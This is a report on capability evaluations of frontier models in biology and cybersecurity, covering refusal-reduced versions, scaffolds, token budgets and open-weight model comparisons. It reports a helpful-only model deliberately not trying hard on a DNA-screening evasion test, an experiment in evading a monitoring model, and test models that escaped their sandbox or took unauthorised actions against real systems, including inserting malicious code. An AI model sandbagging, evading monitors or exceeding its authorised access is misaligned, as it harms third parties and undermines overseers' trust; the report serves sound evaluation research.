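The automated CB-2 tasks and the crop exercise were harmless in themselves. One task, for example, involved a virus that does not cause disease and is used in gene therapy. The final model was unlikely to refuse them, so Anthropic could test the version it was about to release.

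The choice of version matters less for CB-1, because a helpful-only score that was somewhat too low would not have changed the outcome. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached that threshold, as it later treated Claude Opus 5.5, and applies the corresponding safeguards.

It matters more for CB-2. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed this threshold, but called the judgment much less clear than for earlier models. Much of its strongest evidence that the model might have crossed it came from the final version. In the crop exercise, two of three teams of general biologists did better than all three teams that included specialists. The final version also did better than every other Claude model in the gene-therapy virus test.

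The evidence that the model fell short of the threshold was that it rarely produced new ideas and showed poor strategic judgment. Most of the tests that found these weaknesses used the earlier helpful-only version. The final version also lacked new ideas in the crop exercise, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the earlier version alone. Still, if the final version had better judgment than the earlier one the experts probed, it was closer to the threshold than their reports suggest.

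Anthropic had less evidence that the two versions were alike than it had for Opus 4.6. The system card calls the earlier snapshot representative, but a footnote says that Anthropic did not directly compare its performance with the final Mythos 5's. The company expected their risk-relevant abilities to be broadly similar. It could readily have checked this by also running the automated CB-2 tasks on the helpful-only version and comparing the scores.

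### Cyber scores with the filters off

For cybersecurity, Anthropic reported results only for Mythos 5 with its safeguards off, reasoning that these results show what the underlying model can do and what the vetted partners get. In a test based on flaws already fixed in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 produced a full working attack in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%). Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%.

Anthropic published no separate cyber scores for Fable 5. The filters triggered so consistently during the tests that a Fable 5 user would in effect be using Opus 4.8. On this reasoning, the success rate on the Firefox test is about 9% for the public and about 88% for someone who defeats the filters.

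How well the filters work therefore matters a great deal. On another benchmark, they flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300, so the model had often done some work before a filter intervened. Nobody tried to disguise the purpose of these runs, so the 99% detection rate is weak evidence of how often the filters would catch a careful attacker. In separate tests, Anthropic and outside testers attacked the filters, and Anthropic concluded that breaking them was extremely difficult but possible.

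Trained refusals remain when filters are turned off and could have lowered Mythos 5's cyber scores, but a review of test transcripts suggests that they did not. Anthropic had another model, Claude Mythos Preview, grade 2,440 transcripts for refusal, deliberate errors and lack of effort. Anthropic researchers then read the transcripts to which Mythos Preview had given high scores. The review found no reluctance to do a harmful task in any of the 500 cyber transcripts.

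### Reluctance in the helpful-only version

The same review found reluctance in the helpful-only version, from which Anthropic had tried to remove it. Researchers confirmed nine transcripts as worth noting. Eight came from that version during the automated CB-1 tests. In the ninth, the model had declined to cheat on a benchmark.

In six of the eight cases, the model's written reasoning raised the possibility of refusing, but the model then made a serious attempt at the task. The other two came from a test of whether a model can get around the checks that companies run on DNA orders, and in those the model's reasoning included an intention not to try too hard to avoid the checks. Anthropic had not meant a helpful-only version to behave this way, and says the behavior adds some uncertainty to the biology results.

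Anthropic gives several reasons for thinking the effect was small. It found no case in which the reluctance led to a refusal or clearly worse work. In the DNA test, designs that better avoid the checks tend to be worse in other ways, and models make similar compromises for purely technical reasons. The helpful-only version also tends to point out the limits of its own work, so an expert would probably notice it holding back and press it for more. Several of the tests that mattered most for CB-2 were harmless, so the model had no reason to hold back on them.

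The last reason is the strongest, but it applies only to the harmless tests. For the work with experts, Anthropic depends on the experts to notice any reluctance, and they might miss it if the model gave a competent answer but left out a better one. However, the reluctance appeared in only eight of 1,700 transcripts and was visible in the model's reasoning, so Anthropic could presumably find such cases and rerun the tests with different prompts.

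Removing refusals can have other side effects. In February, Anthropic audited a version of Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals and found almost no refusals and no clear sign of deliberate underperformance. But this version made things up slightly more often, mainly when tools or data were missing or broken, though the rate stayed within the range of other recent Claude models. A small increase like this could lower scores on long technical tasks, where one invented figure can spoil the result. This is another reason to test the safety-trained snapshots too and keep the higher score.

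### Removing refusals without training for the task

OpenAI removed the refusals from gpt-oss and then trained it in biology and cybersecurity. A helpful-only version has its refusals removed but does not get the extra training. Anthropic tried to draw out the abilities of Opus 4.6 in other ways, by giving it search and specialist tools, letting it reason at length, and rewriting the prompts after studying where it had failed. Its account of the biology work does not include training on the test tasks.

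Leaving out task training would matter little if that training added little. With gpt-oss, most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser, and a helpful-only version with search tools already includes both changes. But results from one open-weight model from 2025 are weak evidence about a much stronger closed model.

Anthropic has tried task training on Mythos 5 in a different area, testing how often the model could carry out a hidden harmful task without alerting a second model that was monitoring its work and reasoning. In the ordinary test, the success rate was close to zero. Anthropic then fine-tuned the model on successful examples from another set of tasks, and separately used an automated search to find a better prompt. Fine-tuning raised the success rate somewhat, while the prompt raised it more, to 9.2%. The fine-tuned model also declined the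 hidden task more often.

Anthropic concluded that the first score had underestimated the model. The experiment shows that a model can score near zero despite having some ability, even when refusal is not the main cause, and that a modest round of fine-tuning may reveal less of that ability than a good prompt. It covered only 24 tasks, none involving biology, so it cannot show how much training would raise scores on a weapons-related test.

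Whether an attacker could do the training depends on how they got access. Someone who jailbreaks a hosted model does not control its weights. A state that had stolen the weights of Mythos 5 could fine-tune them, and would probably have the staff and computers to do it well. Tests of a helpful-only version leave out a step that such a state could take.

Anthropic, by contrast, argues more generally that AI models usually do less well in real work than in well-defined tests, and that getting the best scientific work out of a model takes expertise in both the science and using such models. It therefore gives less weight to impressive test scores. This argument is fair for amateurs but weaker for a state with its own scientists, which Anthropic also thinks is the attacker most capable of stealing the weights.

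### Versions for particular customers

Some customers legitimately use model versions with weaker safeguards. In February 2026, the main version of Claude Gov, Anthropic's product for United States government work on classified networks, was a variant of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had lightly fine-tuned it to refuse less often in classified settings.

In an audit, Anthropic found that the fine-tuning had made Claude Gov significantly more willing than the standard model to help with tasks that would normally count as misuse, including some for which Anthropic had not meant to reduce refusals. It found little or no change in deception or sabotage, which the audit was designed to look for. The audit examined how the model tended to behave and did not measure how much it could help with a weapon.

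For these abilities, Anthropic relies on tests of the original model. A derivative keeps the safeguard category of the model it came from, so Claude Gov shares Sonnet 4.5's. Light fine-tuning to reduce refusals is unlikely to teach a model much biology, so this rule is sensible for judging ability. But the safety-trained Sonnet 4.5 would be a poor guide to what a Claude Gov user can get in practice, and a helpful-only version would be a closer match.

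Other customers get the ordinary weights without the filters for chemical and biological weapons. The *Risk Report* says one large life sciences company can have up to 10,000 such exemptions, and other exemptions apply to a few hundred people in total. Anthropic reviews these customers by hand. Before November 2025 it exempted large organisations as a whole, but since then it has exempted the individual employees who need it.

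Anthropic also does not require these filters for Claude Gov. It relies on the government's security clearances and closed networks, and says it will serve as many authorised users as it has capacity for. It says millions of people hold the relevant clearances. Far fewer will use the product, but the group that could access a Claude model without these filters is much larger than a laboratory's testing team.

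An attacker who obtained an exempt customer's access key would not have to defeat the filters, but would still face the model's trained refusals unless the customer had a version with fewer of them. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch for leaked keys being sold online, especially those of exempt organisations.

A customer version can also help evaluators understand the main model. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer questions, so its higher score on the weapons-related test is a better measure of both models' knowledge. It still refused some questions, and whether its score passes the level OpenAI treats as indicating High capability depends on how those refusals are counted. Testing a helpful-only version of the same weights could show whether they reach that level.

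## Cyber tests with better tools, scaffolds and larger budgets

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has six security tasks that would each take a human expert eight hours or more. It normally limits a model to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text that the model reads and writes) per task. Under that limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six tasks every time. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth every time, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

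Testers have three ways to raise a model's score without changing its weights or refusals. They can give it a larger token budget, a better scaffold or more attempts. All three tend to work well in cybersecurity because it is usually obvious whether an attack has succeeded, so the model can check its work, correct it and try again.

### Better tools: Project Naptime

In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests that included finding and exploiting flaws in small programs. Language models did badly, and Meta's researchers concluded that current models were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically hard. The model saw a program's source code once and had to reply with a single input that would trigger the flaw. It could not write out its reasoning or run the program.

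Glazunov and Brand built a scaffold called Naptime, which let a model browse the code, run its own scripts, watch the program in a debugger and submit answers for automatic checking. The top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on buffer overflow tests and from 0.24 to 0.76 on advanced memory corruption tests. The buffer overflow gain is the twentyfold improvement that Shah and colleagues cite.

Those figures combine the effect of the tools with the effect of up to twenty attempts. The scores for one model, GPT-4 Turbo, allow a reader to separate them:

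| Test | Scaffold | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | None | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Buffer overflow | Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Memory corruption (corrected) | None | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Memory corruption (corrected) | Naptime | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

Most of the improvement on the buffer overflow tests came from the tools. A single attempt with them scored far higher than twenty attempts without them. The attempts without tools had produced only partial solutions, worth half marks, so Glazunov and Brand expected scores without tools to level off at around 0.50 however often the model tried.

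The headline figure overstates the memory corruption result. Glazunov and Brand had added software that detects memory errors more reliably, and this alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on a single attempt from 0.16 to 0.32. They then noticed that many of the test programs had an unintended easy solution. After they removed it, Naptime's score over twenty attempts fell from 0.76 to 0.55. On the corrected tests, the tools added only 0.06 to the score on a single attempt but 0.23 over twenty.

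Naptime did little for weaker models. On the buffer overflow tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21 after twenty attempts with the tools and 0.19 without them. Glazunov and Brand explain that using several tools in sequence without a mistake requires a certain level of ability. Unclear instructions also held some models back. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 after twenty attempts with Naptime, and up to 0.72 when the researchers added a sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

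Even so, Glazunov and Brand did not think the models were ready to make much difference to a security researcher's daily work. Every test program contained a flaw, whereas much of real security research is working out where to look.

### More attempts: a 36-dollar budget

Experts built Naptime. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) asked how much an attacker could gain with very little money and no outside expertise. They put Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight coding model, in an existing scaffold and tested it on 36 capture-the-flag tasks from a competition for high school students.

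The baseline was an average score of 0.58 on a single attempt. Within a budget of eight hours of computing on an Nvidia H100 chip, which cost less than $36, the researchers raised the score by more than 40%, to above about 0.81.

The researchers tried five ways of spending the money: more attempts, more steps within each attempt, rewriting the prompt after a failure, training the model on its own successes, and having the model redesign its scaffold. Rewriting the prompt worked best. After each failed attempt, the model read the record of that attempt and revised its instructions before trying again. This costs hardly more than repeating the task. A plain pass@k score leaves out any learning between attempts, so it can understate what an attacker could achieve.

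Allowing more steps within one attempt helped less than it might have, because the model often got stuck repeating the same command. A fresh attempt gives it a chance to start differently.

The 40% figure compares one attempt at the baseline with many attempts afterwards, so some of the gain comes from retrying, which would help almost any model. This comparison is a fair measure of the threat only if the attacker can retry freely, but a login page, for example, may lock an account after a few failures. Wei and colleagues call such a target stateful, because it keeps a record of what has already happened, and they count only the score on a single attempt against it. Methods that prepare a model in advance, such as further training, need practice tasks and more computing, so a small budget yields less improvement.

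The training experiment also shows that the version most dangerous on one attempt may not be the most dangerous on ten, so an evaluator should choose the number of attempts before choosing the version to test. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on just 33 records of its own successes. After five passes through these records, it did better than the original on new tasks at every number of attempts tested. After ten passes, it did better on a single attempt at the practice tasks, but its answers had become less varied and its score over many attempts fell.

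The test had only 36 tasks, so each counts for almost three percentage points. The tasks were also easy by current standards, and some of today's models would have almost no room to improve on them. We can therefore infer little about today's models from the exact gain. The researchers' recommendation does not depend on it. They want evaluators to keep raising the number of attempts and steps until the score stops rising, and to publish evidence that it has.

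### Larger token budgets: AISI's cyber range

AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI later received a newer snapshot of Mythos Preview, which completed the range in six of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten.

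With so few attempts, the difference between three and six successes could easily be chance. If the two snapshots were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. But the newer snapshot also succeeded in three of ten attempts at AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before. Together, the two results are better evidence that the newer snapshot was stronger. They also show that an evaluation can go out of date while the model's name stays the same.

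AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator with 100 million tokens could make one long attempt or ten attempts of 10 million tokens each. On this evidence, the ten short attempts would all fail, so on long tasks, running more attempts cannot replace a larger budget per attempt.

The same effect is less pronounced on shorter tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of about 4.6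 doublings. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens.

Attempts with a 50-million-token limit cost about 10 dollars on average and never more than 60. At the average price, running 71 tasks five times each would cost about 3,550 dollars per model. A large developer therefore has little financial reason to stop at a few million tokens, though cost matters more for small outside groups and for very long tasks.

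Irregular suggests choosing a budget by its cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the budget for each attempt grows, this cost usually falls at first because more attempts succeed, then rises because attempts that will never succeed run longer. Suppose an attempt costs $10 and succeeds 20% of the time, so each success costs $50 on average. If a larger budget raises the cost per attempt to $18 and the success rate to 30%, each success costs $60. A criminal looking for profit might choose the smaller budget, but a state determined to enter one particular network would probably pay for the larger one. A test that stops at the budget with the lowest cost per success would therefore underestimate what that state could do.

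The token budget also affects estimates of how fast models are improving. AISI measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a human expert would need) that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best recent models, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, so the higher figure is an extrapolation. AISI also found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, and that the trend in time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. An evaluator who keeps the budget low to make results comparable will therefore miss some of the progress between one model and the next.

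It is less clear whether the best models have reached their limit on the range. AISI's first snapshot of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that the newer snapshot's average had levelled off at a high score, but short of all 32 steps. The paper counts a model as having levelled off if going from 50 million to 100 million tokens adds less than about 0.3 percentage points. Three of the other four models were still improving. The plateau may reflect the scaffold as much as the model, since the researchers used deliberately simple methods.

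Extra tokens help much more on some tests than on others. On a test of medical conversations, McFadyen and colleagues found that a budget hundreds of times the usual size raised the score by only 0.3 points. On a broad exam of expert knowledge, the gain was about 12 points, and it was larger when the model was told after each submission whether its answer was right. AISI thinks tokens help most when a model can check its own work. This fits the gpt-oss study, in which having many copies of the model vote on an answer did not improve its biology scores. Cybersecurity results are therefore a poor guide to how much a larger budget would help in biology.

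The range is also easier to attack than a real target because it has no defenders and setting off alarms carries no penalty. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but cannot say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

### Scaffolds and newer models

Naptime made an enormous difference to GPT-4 Turbo. Whether a special scaffold would do as much for a current model is doubtful, although most of the direct comparisons come from ordinary programming. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of scaffold design, collects published scores for the same models in different scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gives these ranges:

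| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Gap in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 38.8% | 15.6 | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 53.6% | 20.0 | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 | 73.2% | 77.6% | 4.4 | 16% |

The gap between the best and worst scaffolds shrinks from 20 points to about 4, but this overstates how much less the scaffold matters, because a model that already solves 73% of the tasks has less room to improve. The last column, calculated from the scores, gives the share of the worst scaffold's failures that disappear with the best one. That share falls much less than the gap does. The last row also mixes two models, so some of its gap may not come from the scaffolds.

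*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared scaffolds directly on newer models, and its results are consistent with the shrinking gap. It gave four models, including Kimi K3, the same 58 series of coding requests in a minimal scaffold and in three others. None of the other scaffolds raised any model's score above its score in the minimal one, and in five of the twelve comparisons the model did clearly worse.

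*Cochise* (2026) describes a similar change in penetration testing, the practice of attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Early researchers built complex scaffolds that planned the work for the model, but simpler scaffolds replaced these as models got better at planning. The paper raises the possibility that specialised security scaffolds are needed only temporarily, but argues that smaller and cheaper models will still benefit from them.

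Other results suggest that the choice of scaffold still matters in security work. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) tested whether different scaffolds solve the same challenges by running one model in several scaffolds, with the same budget for each challenge. It concluded that a combination of scaffolds was better than any single one. A combination can do better partly because it gets more attempts in total, so the fairest comparison is with a single scaffold given the same number of attempts.

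The scaffold can also affect whether a model refuses. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) compares the ARTEMIS scaffold with several others on a real network. ARTEMIS clearly performed best. The models refused under some of the other scaffolds, but the same models never refused under ARTEMIS. An evaluator who sees a refusal therefore cannot assume that the same released model will refuse every user.

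*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) ran two models in three scaffolds and found that each scaffold tended to produce the same kind of failure in both models. In one scaffold, the models tended to sit idle until time ran out. A tester who used only that scaffold might have concluded that the models were too slow for the task.

These studies give little reason to assume that last year's best scaffold is still the best. A scaffold that divides a task into small steps may help a model that loses track of its plan but hinder one that doesn't. A developer that reuses an old scaffold for a new model should therefore also run the model in a minimal scaffold and keep the higher score. A model that gains nothing from today's scaffolds might still gain from one built next year.

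Old models need retesting as scaffolds improve. The weights of gpt-oss have not changed since its release, but OpenAI tested its cyber abilities with simple scaffolds, and anyone can now run the model in a newer one. Tokens may also become cheaper, so more people could afford large token budgets. A low score on an open-weight model is evidence about what people could do with it at the time of the test.

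AISI keeps a simple scaffold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over several years, and it accepts that this understates what they can do. To estimate the danger from a particular model, it also needs to test with a larger budget and a better scaffold.

### Harm caused by the tests

A test that gives a capable model good tools, a large budget and no safeguards can itself do damage. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for cyber ability got out of their test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, the site for sharing models.

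OpenAI first said that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, all with cyber refusals reduced for testing. After a longer investigation, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* attributed the incident mainly to an internal research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol. The public had access to neither the research model nor the versions with reduced refusals.

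Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models also got into a Modal Labs customer's environment and a user's account at another service. A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI later asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, for an independent analysis. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The analysis therefore does not cover the June decision to let the test continue, which is probably the decision other evaluators could learn most from.

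OpenAI afterwards paused some of its training for two weeks. As of 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many research projects involving cybersecurity or its new model Astra were delayed until they could meet a stricter security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also planned to rewrite its safety rules. Anthropic reviewed its own tests and said it had found evidence that its models had also breached real systems.

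AISI had its own incident between 25 and 28 July, which Lagonsin (2026) reports in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*. AISI was running cyber challenges with internet access on and the classifiers that detect cyber misuse off. In 10 of 122 runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled. In the most serious case, a model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

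AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and began a full investigation. According to AISI's technical paper, as quoted by the blogger Simon Willison (2026), the attempts failed and AISI knew of no real-world harm. But the tests ran over four days, so how long the activity went unnoticed matters more than how quickly AISI responded.

The two incidents had different causes. OpenAI's models gained internet access they were not supposed to have, while AISI had given its models access on purpose. Better isolation would address OpenAI's problem, but AISI's requires limits on what a model can reach and someone watching closely enough to stop a run early.

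Neither incident shows how much the missing safeguards contributed, because neither included a controlled comparison with the released versions. Two of the seven models in AISI's runs took unauthorised actions, so switching off the filters did not lead every model to do so. The length of the runs may also have mattered, since a model that works for longer has more opportunities to leave its assigned task.

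Evaluators could avoid most of this danger by cutting off internet access, but a real attacker's model would have that access, so a test without it may underestimate what the attacker could achieve. Simulated websites and services can replace some of what is lost. Where they can't, evaluators have to decide whether a more accurate score is worth the risk to people who never agreed to the test.

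## Outside tests of open-weight models as released

Outside evaluators can build altered versions of open-weight models, but the main government tests of open-weight models in 2026 used the developers' weights unaltered. These tests matter because developers do little comparable testing. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026 against four criteria for evaluating such models in proportion to their risks. One family met all four criteria, and most met none.

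### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its cyber abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency, published the assessment on 17 July, when anyone could already have been modifying the model for a month.

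One of the main cyber tests was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, a model receives the vulnerable software and the fix, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Sixteen markers record its progress, from causing a crash to taking full control. The score is the share of markers it reaches across all the tasks, so a score of 20% doesn't mean the model took full control in a fifth of the cases. CAISI also used a set of difficult capture-the-flag tasks.

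| Model | ExploitBench | Capture-the-flag tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

CAISI tested a compressed copy of GLM-5.2 that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, which roughly halves the memory needed. It chose this copy because Z.ai seems to serve it to users. Compression can make a model slightly worse, so if it affected the comparison, it put GLM-5.2 at a disadvantage. To check for this, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published results on a science test and a mathematics test, which makes a large loss of performance unlikely. But both tests require only short answers, while an ExploitBench task can run to 300 messages, so small errors have more chance to add up. An attacker with enough hardware could avoid any such loss by using the uncompressed weights.

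CAISI switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, which the public cannot do. This gives a fairer picture of what the underlying models can do, so the 17-point gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 is a gap in ability. It does not show which model would be more useful to an attacker, because the public version of Opus 4.8 has filters and a downloaded GLM-5.2 does not.

CAISI separately tested the publicly available versions of the models on ten ExploitBench tasks. It counted how many messages each model completed before it began to refuse or a filter blocked it, and found that GLM-5.2 never refused.

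CAISI tested all the models, open and closed, with their trained refusals intact. This probably made little difference to GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench, because it never refused there. Refusals could have lowered the closed models' scores, in which case the true gap is wider than the table shows.

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 with 30 requests that had a plainly malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. A tester could therefore have concluded that GLM-5.2 had solid cyber safeguards or none at all, depending on whether they used only these requests or only ExploitBench. The ExploitBench result is the better guide to what the safeguards would prevent, because an attacker could presumably leave out the malicious purpose.

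CAISI calls its safeguard results a lower bound because it tried to get past the refusals only with prompts and did not alter the weights. The capability scores are also a lower bound, since CAISI did not train the model further and used a simple scaffold. Even a small adjustment can raise scores, as in CAISI's mathematics tests, where GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% higher with a prompt from Z.ai that specifies the answer format.

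### How far open-weight models trail

Evaluators often estimate how many months open models lag behind closed ones. They find the closed model that performs about as well as the open one and count the time between the two releases. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 as about four months behind in cybersecurity and about six months behind overall, with overall performance similar to that of GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

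To combine many tests into one figure, CAISI uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for grading exams. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, then chooses the values that best fit the results. On the scale in CAISI's charts, the chance that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((δ − θ)/400)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. A model 400 points stronger has ten-to-one odds of solving it, or a chance of about 91%. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, and estimated its overall ability at 800 and that of Opus 4.6 at 999. Under this formula, Opus 4.6 has a chance of about 76% of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

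The formula treats ability as a single quantity, so it assumes that a model better at one task is better at all of them, which isn't exactly true of real models. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly above Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests but well below it on the capture-the-flag tasks, at an estimated 32% against 46%. A model's lag therefore depends on the mix of tests. DeepSeek's choice of tests put V4 Pro about level with models two months old, while CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not have picked them to produce a longer lag.

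AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cybersecurity alone. It reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

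AISI used 70 short security tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could manage to eight that call for more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and its score was its average success rate. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Each open model still matched the same closed ones when AISI repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens per task and its full set of 96 tasks, so the small token budget doesn't explain why the open models' lag was short.

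The institute also ran both models ten times on The Last Ones, its 32-step cyber range, with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. On average, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models for cybersecurity even at its release. DeepSeek V4 Pro was therefore more than seven months behind on this test, so the range of four to seven months fits only GLM-5.2.

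AISI cannot tell whether models stall because they lack a security skill or because they lose track of a long task. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found a similar pattern, with GLM-5.2 often completing the early stages of an attack but solving none of the tasks in two sets that require long chains of steps. If the main problem is losing track, a better scaffold might fix it without changing the weights.

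AISI did not tune its methods to open-weight models, so it says its tests probably understate what these models can do, though only slightly. Earlier experiments give mixed evidence on whether the gap is slight. When OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be harmful, the model's cyber scores barely improved. But Wei and colleagues raised a small open-weight model's score by more than 40% for less than $36, partly by letting it retry. Neither experiment used a model as strong as GLM-5.2, so it is still unknown how large the gap is.

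The equal token limits also don't account for differences in price. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run of The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker with $85 could buy one run with Opus 4.6 or about 71 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The extra runs would help only with steps that the model can sometimes complete. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its own costs may have differed.

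AISI treats the lag as the time defenders have to prepare before people can download models as capable as today's best closed ones. A modified model might shorten that time, but a small gain in score does not always mean a small change in the lag. Closed models made one of their largest jumps in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A modified GLM-5.2 could be noticeably better than Opus 4.6 and still fall well short of both. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump.

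### Kimi K3 before and after its weights came out

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested it together before the weights were public, but the way it was hosted limited them to a few tests. They again switched off the system-level safeguards on the closed American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the tests, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact ExploitBench scores.

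| Model | ExploitBench | Tasks in which it took full control (of 41) | Average step reached on The Last Ones (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | 0 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 0 | 17 |
| Leading US models, average | 76.2% | 20 | 28.5 |

GLM-5.2 scored three points higher here than in CAISI's own earlier assessment. The two institutes don't explain the difference, which is larger than the error CAISI reported. The setup may have changed between the two tests. The newer GLM-5.2 score is therefore the better one to compare with Kimi K3's, and using the older one would increase Kimi K3's lead from about 8 points to 11.

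Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. One success shows that the model can do this, but ten attempts are too few to estimate precisely how often it would succeed. If the true rate is one in ten, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

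The Decoder suggests a reason why Kimi K3 might be weaker in cybersecurity than in general tests. A White House adviser has accused Moonshot of training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced cyberattack requests, so a model trained on Claude's public answers would see few examples of that work. This explanation is speculative and depends on the accusation being true. If it is right, Kimi K3's low score partly reflects a lack of training examples, which someone with the weights could try to add through further training.

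AISI said it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 once the weights were public. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since released them, but neither institute appears to have published a retest. The institutes updated their joint assessment on 12 August, but they still call its results preliminary and still base their estimate of the model's overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. The best public evidence about Kimi K3 therefore dates from before anyone outside Moonshot could modify it.

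### Refusals that spoil a comparison

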